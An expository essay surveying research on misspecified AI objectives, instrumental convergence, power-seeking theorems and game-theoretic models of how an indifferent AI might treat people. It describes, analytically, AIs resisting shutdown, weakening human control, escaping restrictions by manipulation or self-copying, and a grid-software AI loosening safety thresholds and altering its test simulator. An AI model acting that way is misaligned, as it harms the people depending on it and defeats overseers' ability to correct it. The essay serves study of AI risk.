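A floor helps if it is high enough. If the AI cannot touch the last 25 square kilometres of farmland, the islanders end up with a utility of 15, the same as they started with. With a floor of 40 they would get the best possible outcome, and with a floor of 9 their utility would fall to 12.4. But something has to stop the AI from lowering the floor, since it would gain by doing so. Natural limits don't offer much protection, because the lowest possible value of a person's health is death.

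The islanders would also do well if the AI stopped early. Stopping at 10 square kilometres of factories would give them the best possible result, even though the AI's objective ignores food. But it is difficult to know when to stop, because somebody who watched only the AI's score would see it rise steadily from 1 to 50 and have no reason to intervene.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the AI hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy also values the named attributes as the person would, given the current levels of the omitted ones, any rise in the proxy raises her utility by the same amount. On the island, though, all the land is already in use, so an AI that had to leave the farms alone could not build anything.

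This remedy also requires the robot to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. Amodei and colleagues had already looked at ways to penalise change in general. A robot that tried to keep the world close to its initial state would resist all change, including natural change and people's actions. A better baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. If the designer instead penalised the robot's ability to influence things, the robot might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

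The other remedy is to update the objective as the robot works. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This guarantees nothing against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a trivial gain in one the proxy includes before she had time to react. Her only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from omitted attributes only to add to those in the proxy.

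With an efficient AI, the person can do well by always naming the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. At the start, the sensitivity of factory land is 0.5 and that of farmland is about 0.14, so "more factories" is a good objective for now. The two sensitivities become equal at 10 square kilometres of factories, and she should switch the AI off then. If the AI converts one square kilometre a day and she checks every nine days, her first check will come exactly when utility peaks. If she checks every thirty days, she will find 31 square kilometres of factories and a utility of 14.3, which is lower than at the start.

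She can even reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each is hard to implement. They also note that the robot must not hinder her from changing its objective. That is a strong assumption about an AI that maximises factory land, which would lose 40 square kilometres of factories if she switched it off at the best moment for the islanders.

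### Objectives that mention everything

The theorem applies only when the proxy leaves an attribute out completely. It would not cover an AI whose objective was x + 0.1y, which includes everything the islanders care about. That AI would still pave the whole island, because it would gain 1 and lose only 0.1 for every square kilometre it converted. So an objective can be disastrous for people without omitting them, and two later papers study other kinds of error.

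*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers objectives that reward a means to an end as if it were the end itself. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy them, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys vegetables will keep cooking them when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

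Their main example has three states, which we'll call the waiting room, the stepping stone and the goal. An agent that tries to leave the waiting room succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then arrives at the stepping stone, where each step gives a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and leads back to the waiting room. The person wants the highest possible average reward per step. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on averages about 0.97.

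Now suppose the agent's objective is correct except that it gives 5 for the stepping stone instead of −1. The agent can collect 5 at every step by staying there. Going on to the goal would mean another long wait and an average of only about 1 by the same objective. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, and the person gets an average of −1, the worst possible result.

Their theorem covers objectives that mix the true reward of a state with its *value*, roughly the reward the person can expect to follow from it. If value makes up at least a fraction β of the mixture, the proof shows that the agent gets the worst result whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². M must be above 900 if the mixture is 10% value, and above 90,000 if it is 1%. Small errors can be disastrous, but the smaller the error, the more extreme the environment has to be. In any one version of the example,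 a small enough error does no harm. The theorem covers only this three-state example, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge.

They also explain that such an error could arise when a reward function is learned from people's choices between short sequences of events. This common method assumes that people judge only what happens during each sequence. If people also think about what each sequence leads to, the method can mistake value for reward. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there indefinitely, although it still needed to fetch a key.

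In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make an objective safe. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores higher when there are fewer outages and its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI therefore loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

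One definition of catastrophe compares a robot that acts at random with one that pursues a random objective. A humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective would be very good at achieving it, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

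Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how many bits of information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome when the environment isn't known in advance. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what a random objective would achieve. The designer has to identify safe outcomes without knowing which ones the agent will be able to reach, so she needs a long list. If each outcome has a one in a billion chance of being reachable, she needs to list about a billion.

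Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a billion such descriptions would be prohibitive. But the formula counts only the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be much less. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the threshold is one half, D is about 4 bits, so the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. No one could collect that much by asking people yes-or-no questions, but a collection of books could hold it. Whether the amount is prohibitive depends on how rare safe outcomes are.

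The theorem also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about how good one outcome is from how good another is. If it learned that people object to arsenic in their water, it could not infer that they would also object to cyanide. In a second version, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human preferences have much more structure than this, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment for future work.

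Neither version requires the objective to omit anything. An objective could refer to people throughout and still contain too little information to be safe. But the theorems don't show that every small error is dangerous. Suppose the designer knows that her preferences have the form G + wH, and her only mistake is setting w slightly too low. Correcting this would take very few bits, but the theorems don't apply here because they rule out preferences with this kind of structure.

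Marklund and colleagues' last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging, and it matches what happened on the island. It applies when some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. In that case, however few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy and some limit on how hard the agent optimises it that would leave her better off than an uninformed agent would.

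### From the score to the trained model

All of these results are about an agent that actually maximises the objective somebody gave it. That is a reasonable description of a program that searches through plans and picks the one with the highest score, but it is less clearly true of the large AI models that companies train today. During training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network so that its behaviour scores better, and the company then deploys the network without the score.

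Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. They also point out that developers often stop training early and freeze a model's parameters before deploying it. From then on, the model is not explicitly optimising the objective, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such frozen systems are safe to future work.

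A teacher who marks essays only for spelling may still have pupils who care about other parts of writing. Likewise, a model trained on a score that leaves people out entirely could still pick up some concern for them from the human writing it learned from. A model could also give people's welfare zero weight even though its score rewarded every kindness, if it had learned to be kind only as a way to get a high score.

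## Why indifference could still be deadly

Suppose an AI does give human welfare zero weight, whether because its designers left people out or for some other reason. It still needs a motive for harming anyone. The argument that it would have one runs as follows:

1. The AI gives human welfare zero weight.
2. More resources always serve its goal.
3. People occupy, use or consist of such resources, or they could interfere with the AI.
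4. Taking the resources, or putting a stop to the interference, costs the AI less than it yields.
5. The AI is able to do so.

Therefore the AI does so, and people die or lose what they need to live.

The argument also assumes that the AI does whatever serves its goal best. Suppose that seizing some farmland would gain the paperclip AI B paperclips, cost it C paperclips and lower human welfare by h. By the formula U = G + wH, the AI comes out ahead by

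B − C − w·h

If w is zero, the last term vanishes. The AI then takes the farmland whenever B is greater than C, however large h is.

### What zero weight removes

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes writers on AI risk for conflating several claims. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, or it might pursue some power but stop well short of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

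A zero-weight AI lacks the first of those scruples by definition. It could still have the others, but Thorstad's example is persuasive mostly because he cares about people, so it is mainly a reason to doubt that real AIs would give human welfare zero weight.

Thorstad doubts this. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which he says was far from the best model available, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model understands what people mean by such an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what it values.

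### Why an AI would want more of everything

The case for the resource premise goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

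Omohundro (2008) begins with a robot that plays chess. Without special precautions, he writes, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". Nobody has to program these behaviors into a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, because it can search more moves with more computing power and can't win if it is switched off.

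Part of this is close to a truth of logic. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a limited result about an agent that gains new options. Suppose the old options remain available, cost no more than before and are worth as much as before. If Π₁ is the old set of plans and Π₂ is the larger set that contains it, then

best expected value in Π₂ ≥ best expected value in Π₁

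Extra options cannot make an agent's best plan worse, because the agent can always ignore them. But they may not improve the plan either. An extra tonne of steel, for example, is no use to an AI that has already finished its only job. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that acquiring resources seldom just adds options, since it takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response.

Resources an AI could get without giving anything up would never hinder its goal, but they would not always advance it. The argument that indifference could be deadly requires only that the AI would still have some use for the resources people depend on by the time it could take them.

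### A universe divided into regions

A common reply is that an AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to find out when this would be true.

The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and what it can do there depends on the resources it sends. Resources can be technologies as well as energy or matter. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and always follows a plan with the highest possible total.

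The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there. It then acts in that region only to raise the scores of other regions. If people live there, the agent gives their welfare zero weight.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a *cheap lunch* as a series of actions in one region that returns at least as many resources as it uses. For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels later return more than it took to build them. The main theorem says that every optimal plan takes resources from a region if a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan that scores higher in the other regions than the agent could score in them without taking anything from this one.

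The proof combines the cheap lunch with the better plan. The other regions then score more than u, and the score of the region that supplied the resources doesn't change, so the total is higher than under any plan that leaves that region alone.

The theorem shows only that the agent takes something, which could be a single useful pebble. To conclude that the agent strips the region bare, we have to apply the same reasoning repeatedly to whatever is left, as long as the next item is worth more than the resources needed to remove it.

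In the toy example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe, this process runs almost to completion. Each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning any bit, which permanently turns it into an X, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the agent cares about a factory that reads 0000 and is indifferent to a village that reads 1011. If it leaves the village alone, the best it can do is burn two of the factory's 0s and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the whole village, it can change all four and score 4. The village ends up as XXXX, although the pattern 1011 might have mattered a great deal to its residents. In general, as long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the village has bits, every optimal plan burns all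 of the village's bits or all but one.

A little concern for the village might not save it. In another version of the theorem, the agent's score for the region can vary by at most δ. If the plan that uses the region's resources beats u by more than δ, every optimal plan still takes some of them. This is the condition B − C > w·h in different notation.

An indifferent agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use up more than the agent would gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the agent in their model is more or less omniscient and stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes its survival or death hard to model. They also acknowledge that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it shows what someone has to defend to claim that an indifferent AI would ignore us.

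### Goals that end, and goals that can't wait

The resource premise looks weakest when an AI has a goal it can complete. An AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips doesn't seem to need the solar system's resources.

Even with a finite goal, an indifferent AI could be deadly if it tries to remove every remaining doubt about success. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, discusses Minsky's story of an AI that turns the planet into computers to settle a mathematical conjecture. One proof is enough, but if the AI maximises the *probability* of finding one, more computers could still raise that probability a little. An AI that has made a million paperclips might similarly be only 99.99% sure that it had counted them correctly, and a zero-weight AI would sacrifice any number of people for the last 0.01% if doing so took few enough resources.

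A designer could tell the AI to accept any plan that is good enough, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares object that building a second, powerful AI that maximises the goal would be a reliable way to pass the threshold. The threshold does allow that plan but doesn't favour it, and an AI that could pass the threshold with a small workshop might use the workshop instead.

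Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if reliably safe AI proves infeasible, we might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a stranger exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

Short horizons weaken the premise too. If an AI has a *discount factor* of 0.9 per day, it values a paperclip tomorrow at 0.9 of a paperclip today, and a paperclip in a hundred days at 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. It would have almost no interest in a steel mill that took a hundred days to build. But an impatient AI may also be unwilling to spend a day working around people. In his reply to Soares, Christiano mentioned high discount rates as a reason an AI might kill people.

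### What the power theorems prove

Omohundro's claim covered nearly all advanced systems, so it needs more support than a single example of a goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what would be best for an agent under *most* goals.

In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A *reward function* says how much each state pays, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for moving around that collects the most reward over time. The *power* of a state is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

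POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor and V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave a state, such as being switched off, that state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can move freely between two states and stay in either, each has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two draws, which averages 2/3.

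The main results don't depend on drawing rewards at random. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to two rooms and an off state in six orders. The off state gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, a patient agent does better by staying on and settling in the room with the 3. With ninety-nine rooms and a hundred different rewards, the off state would be best in one of every hundred orders. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments where, if the names of the states are ignored, one choice leaves open everything that another does and possibly more.

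Turner and colleagues prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in many environments where an agent can be shut down. The argument from indifference also needs the claim that very patient agents with optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture. Thorstad points out that "power" in their sense is just a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an agent might want it to save the whales.

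He also objects to arguing from counts of reward functions. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep forever but never leave. If there are ninety-nine ways of counting sheep and two rooms outside, the highest reward will be in Dreamland for about 98% of reward functions. The reasoning used to show that most agents avoid shutdown would therefore also show that most agents choose to count sheep.

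If this were true, we could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about equally. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, including when staying on leads to more of them.

A related difficulty is that an agent pursues its actual rewards, regardless of what it would do under a shuffled version of them. If the off state has the highest reward, the agent switches itself off. The shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead.

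Companies don't compute optimal policies for their AI models. Turner and colleagues left the extension to learned policies to future work, and Turner's 2022 dissertation later covered a wide range of decision procedures that someone could redirect from one goal to another. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a further argument, by Krakovna and Kramar, that an agent which learns some goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in new situations. Their argument is also theoretical, and it assumes that the agent has learned a goal. Clark notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward.

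Other philosophers have found a smaller effect than Omohundro expected. According to Clark, Dmitri Gallow concluded that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later, but did not find that it would be more likely than not to promote its own survival. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He doubts how useful the claim is for making predictions, partly because some options give an agent neither more nor less power than others.

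These objections are good reasons not to infer from the theorems that a typical AI will seize resources. They weaken the five-premise argument less, because it concerns a particular zero-weight AI. If that AI wants as many paperclips as possible, it has a use for more steel, even if most other goals would give it no reason to acquire more.

### How people get in the way

The things people need to stay alive are far more useful to an AI than the atoms people are made of, which Yudkowsky's famous sentence mentions. Eight billion people weigh roughly half a billion tonnes, less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass, so their bodies are a poor reason to get rid of them.

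In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that an AI could kill everyone without touching them or giving them any thought. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, it would get an enormous amount of energy and the Earth would freeze.

Soares also argues that the AI might have reason to think about people, because a civilisation that has just built one superintelligence could build another. The second one could be a match for the AI even if people alone were not. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them indefinitely, especially since they would keep trying to get around the surveillance.

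A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with what it takes to keep the person alive. This may well be right, and it would matter a lot to an AI that had some reason to keep people. A zero-weight AI would spend resources on guards and food only if killing people took more resources or if people were useful enough to make up the difference.

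*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) includes a similar point in its step-by-step version of the extinction argument. Humans will probably object to many changes to their environment, even ones they could survive, so wiping them out in advance could be useful to an AI.

So zero final weight doesn't make people neutral in practice. Clark works this out for an AI that people can switch off or redirect. Let X be how much of its goal the AI would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss if they do. The AI then expects to achieve

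X − v·L

Suppose the paperclip AI would make a million paperclips if left alone, but there is a 2% chance that people will intervene, which would reduce its output by 500,000 paperclips on average. The possibility of interference therefore lowers its expected output by 10,000 paperclips. The AI would give up anything less than 10,000 paperclips to make sure nobody interfered. It is not hostile to people and gives their welfare no final value, but their ability to interfere has an instrumental value of minus 10,000 paperclips.

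The AI has a reason to keep people who are useful to it. If they also run power stations worth 50,000 paperclips to the AI, it is on balance 40,000 paperclips better off with them than without them, at least until it can run the stations itself using few resources.

Clark lists three ways an AI could deal with interference besides removing people: it can comply so that nobody wants to intervene, make itself indispensable, or influence the people in charge. His argument doesn't settle which of these the AI would choose, because that depends on what it would have to give up for each. He thinks an AI whose goal required people to do well could still want to weaken their control over it, although killing them would defeat its purpose. An AI that gives human welfare zero weight has no such reason to rule out killing.

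The conclusion also depends on how the AI regards being corrected. Clark assumes that its goal requires it to keep running and that it treats human intervention neither as evidence about what it should be doing nor as a way of catching its mistakes. If the AI thought people mostly stepped in when it was about to destroy its own factory, L would be negative and it would want them to keep watching, even if it cared nothing for their welfare. Clark concedes that, with all its conditions attached, the claim is "nearly analytic". It establishes an incentive, but the strength of that incentive depends on v and L, and nobody has measured either.

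### Whether it is worth the trouble

An indifferent AI would have a reason to use the biosphere for energy if the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract. Soares and Benson-Tilsen both reject the common objection that a powerful AI would have no reason to bother with the Earth because space is full of energy and matter. The AI doesn't have to choose between the sun and the biosphere, so it doesn't matter which contains more energy.

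Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that an average square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in living things. Burning everything alive on it would yield as much energy as ten days of sunshine. The living things on all of Earth's land would yield roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules, which the sun gives off in about 40 microseconds.

A zero-weight AI has no reason to forgo even a small gain from the biosphere, though this makes the biosphere look hardly worth taking. Similarly, a lottery winner may still cash a twenty-pound cheque if the bank is on her way home. Soares adds that a little extra energy early on could speed up the AI's space probes and let them reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

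The AI can take both at once only if it has enough machines. If a robot can collect 10 units of energy a day from the asteroid belt and only 3 on Earth, the AI will send its robots to the asteroids first. It will turn to Earth once the best asteroids are taken, or once it can build and run extra robots for less than 3 units a day. A shortage of machines would therefore give people more time, but wouldn't protect them indefinitely.

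Other factors could give the AI stronger reasons to spare people. People might fight back, or trading with them might be worth more than using their resources as raw materials. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade, but only while it gains more from trade than from force. The AI's other aims might also include a rule against killing, and breaking that rule would add to C.

### Whether the AI could do it

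An AI's motives are harmless if it has no means to act on them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include this condition when they say what a sufficiently powerful agent would do, "assuming it could find some way to do it". Clark says an AI has "a regret" if it would like to reduce human control but has no worthwhile way to do it.

Kovarik and colleagues collect the usual reasons for expecting a powerful enough AI to get around its restrictions. It might manipulate people and organisations into acting for it, copy itself, or build successors that the restrictions don't cover. Any physical barrier is part of the world, so the AI could sabotage it, and the designers can't foresee every action that the laws of physics allow. Kovarik and colleagues describe this argument without endorsing it, and they simply assume an AI capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation.

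How close any real system could come to this is a separate question, because intelligence doesn't automatically bring factories, energy or cooperation. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that human extinction also needs its own explanation, because people live in many places and circumstances, and a disaster that wrecked most of civilisation might leave survivors who could adapt. Someone who thinks an AI would kill everyone has to explain why attempts to intervene, survive and recover would all fail. Soares's frozen Earth scenario explains this, but only for an AI that can already enclose the sun.

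Formal models don't help much here. Kovarik and colleagues argue that a model informative enough to test the extinction argument must let the agent dismantle almost anything, include outcomes that represent human extinction and capture at least one way around restrictions. For example, it could contain other agents who react, or restrictions that the AI can tamper with. The Bit Universe falls short because nobody in the village can resist and the agent stands outside the world. A model that met all the conditions might be too complicated to solve, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the risk could therefore be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not it is real.

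### Which premises carry the most weight

The argument depends most on its premises about zero weight and capability. The resource premise fails for an AI that can achieve its goal with few resources and then stop, but the version the argument needs is very plausible for an open-ended goal like maximising paperclips. People clearly depend on things such an AI could use.

An AI's reasons for harming people change as it becomes more capable. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity has good reason to guard against interference, but an attack might fail or do it more harm than good. If nobody could resist the AI, people would pose little threat to it and it could take their resources with almost no effort or risk, but those resources would be a tiny part of what it could get elsewhere. Whether it took them could then depend, as Christiano argued, on whether its concern for people was exactly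 zero or just very small.

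## When trade or deterrence would protect people from an indifferent AI

An AI that gives human welfare zero weight takes what people own whenever it would gain more than it would lose. People might still be safe from it, even though it doesn't care about them, if they could make it lose more than it gained, either by punishing it or by withholding something useful to it.

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, has worked this idea out in the most detail. He argues that "under surprisingly weak conditions" even a superintelligence that gives human welfare zero weight would stop short of taking everything. He models a paperclip-making AI that needs people's zinc in four games, and each game after the first removes one of people's protections. The reasoning comes from older economic work on how strong rulers treat weak subjects.

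### Punishing theft

In the simplest game, people have a government that is strong enough to punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can let the theft go, or they can pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, but invented numbers make the game easier to follow:

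| What happens | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | 30 | 30 |
| The AI steals it and people do nothing | 100 | −50 |
| The AI steals it and people punish the AI | −20 | −20 |

We can solve the game by starting at the end. After a theft, people lose 20 if they punish the AI and 50 if they don't, so they punish it. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc, because it gets 30 from buying and −20 from stealing and being punished. If punishing the AI made people lose 80 instead of 20, they wouldn't punish it, and the AI would foresee that and steal. So to deter theft, people must be able to hurt the AI and still find it worthwhile after the theft. Thompson adds that people may tolerate some theft by AIs for the same reason that no society pays for perfect policing.

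A court also has to find the right AI and have something to take from it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in many cheaper agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI asks why her network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. Punishing some other AI won't deter the one that did the harm.

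As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that people would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued, and every action it took would carry a digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need the company's assets to pursue their goals, so a fine would hinder them whatever their goals were. Arbel and colleagues expect these AIs to share control only with others that have the same goals, so that each company would gradually come to behave like a single agent. Fines might then deter an indifferent AI, but only while people can still enforce them.

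### Taking less than everything

Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories. The game now repeats forever. In each period the AI can buy zinc or seize all or part of it. People can stay where they are or move some of their production to a rival's territory. If the AI ever seizes everything, they leave for good.

In the next game, one AI dominates all the others, so people have nowhere to go. The AI can still tax people by taking part of their output every period and giving nothing in return. If it seizes everything instead, people have little reason to make much zinc afterwards. Thompson takes this idea from Mancur Olson's work on predatory rulers. A ruler who expects to keep a territory has a stake in what its people produce.

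Both games lead to the same condition. Let S be the AI's gain from seizing everything once, s its lower gain in each later period, and T its gain in each period if it only taxes or skims. Let δ be its discount factor per period. Taxing forever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

and seizing everything is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ)

The AI taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S(1 − δ) + δs, which rearranges to

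δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Then 90δ must be at least 60, so δ must be at least two thirds. Seizing everything would gain the AI an extra 60 now and lose it 30 in every later period. If δ is exactly two thirds, those later losses are worth 60 today, so the AI is indifferent between the two plans.

The AI never buys zinc in either game, because Thompson assumes it always gains more by taking. He describes the AI as a rational autocrat when it taxes people. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate or a cap on its share, so that people felt safe enough to produce more. It might also enslave them. Thompson grants that it would then provide food, healthcare and education only as far as these raised output.

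He expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But it could still lose its territory to a rival. If it values all periods equally but has a 40% chance of losing the territory in each one, it should value the next period's zinc at only 0.6 of today's. That is below 0.67, so it would seize everything now. Rivals can therefore make an AI less willing to wait, even though they also give people somewhere to go.

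Fleeing to a rival AI also helps only if the rival takes less than the AI people are leaving. Thompson assumes that it does, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, but benevolence is ruled out if all the AIs give human welfare zero weight. People who flee can take their skills with them but not the mines.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last game the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it gains nothing by preserving people's output for later. People now move first, and they can make a lot of zinc or only enough for themselves. The AI steals the zinc if they make a lot, but if they make very little, it gains more by doing something else. Instead of stealing, it can ignore people or pay them now for zinc they will make later.

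Suppose the AI gains 15 by ignoring people and 30 by buying zinc from them. The zinc arrives later, so the purchase is worth 30β to the AI now, where β is its discount factor over the wait. The AI pays in advance if β is at least 15/30, or 0.5. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they stay poor. If the AI pays, people deliver the zinc as promised, because it would take whatever they had left if they didn't.

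Thompson adapted this game from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. He presents it as the bleakest of the four, although people paid in advance get the same payoff as in ordinary trade. The result depends on people being free to stop working. In Thompson's game, the AI can't stand over the miners and threaten them into producing, though that might be cheaper than paying them.

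Thompson concludes from the four games that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is too impatient to value what they would make later. If enforcement, escape or patience is strong enough on its own, the AI won't take everything.

### Replacing people

Thompson's AI can't replace people with machines. The later gain s is low because output collapses once people have lost everything, but an AI that had seized the mines and power stations might run them itself. Suppose that machines on the same land would yield 50 in every period after the seizure. If δ is two thirds, taxing people forever is worth

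40 / (1 − 2/3) = 120

while seizing everything and bringing in the machines is worth

100 + (2/3 × 50) / (1 − 2/3) = 200

The AI therefore replaces people, even though it is patient enough to tax them in Thompson's version of the game. More patience would not save them, because replacing them earns the AI 100 instead of 40 at the start and 50 instead of 40 from then on.

With a δ of two thirds, the AI would keep people if the machines cost more than 80 to build. With a δ of 0.95, it would keep them only if the machines cost more than 250, because a patient AI puts more value on the extra 10 it would get in every later period. Patience protects people only as long as they yield more than their replacements. If machines yielded 25 a period instead of 50, the AI would keep taxing people as long as δ was at least 0.8.

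The AI could replace people with machines even if the people produced more. Suppose people make 70 units a period and need 30 to live on, which leaves 40 for the AI. Machines that make 60 and use 10 in power and repairs would leave it 50.

Punishment would be the only one of Thompson's protections that still worked once such machines existed. The AI would lose nothing if people fled to a rival or refused to make zinc, and a rival with the same machines would have no reason to want those people.

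### Horses, ants and bees

Thompson gives a reason to expect people to stay useful. Even if the AI were better than people at producing zinc, it might leave the job to them because its processing power had more valuable uses, such as interstellar engineering. He relies on the *law of comparative advantage*, usually credited to the economist David Ricardo. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

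*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the law with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

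Yudkowsky accepts the law of comparative advantage but denies that it makes the weaker party's land or sunlight safe. In his example, trade saves Freedonia one hour, but a selfish Freedonia would seize Sylvania's fields if that saved it two. He points out that horses could still end up in glue factories after cars arrived, and that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. The law assumes that both parties continue to exist. But a horse may cost more in hay than its work earns, even if it does the job it is best suited to.

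This is a good objection because comparative advantage can explain what work an AI would give people if it kept them, but not whether it would keep them. That depends on how much the AI could produce with their land and energy if they were gone. The objection doesn't show that machines will soon use those resources more productively than people do, however, and keeping people could remain worthwhile to the AI for a long time.

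Katja Grace (2023), on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, also thought people might stay useful longer than others expect. She was answering the common remark that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Ants could do many jobs people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects and carrying glue to cracks nobody can reach.

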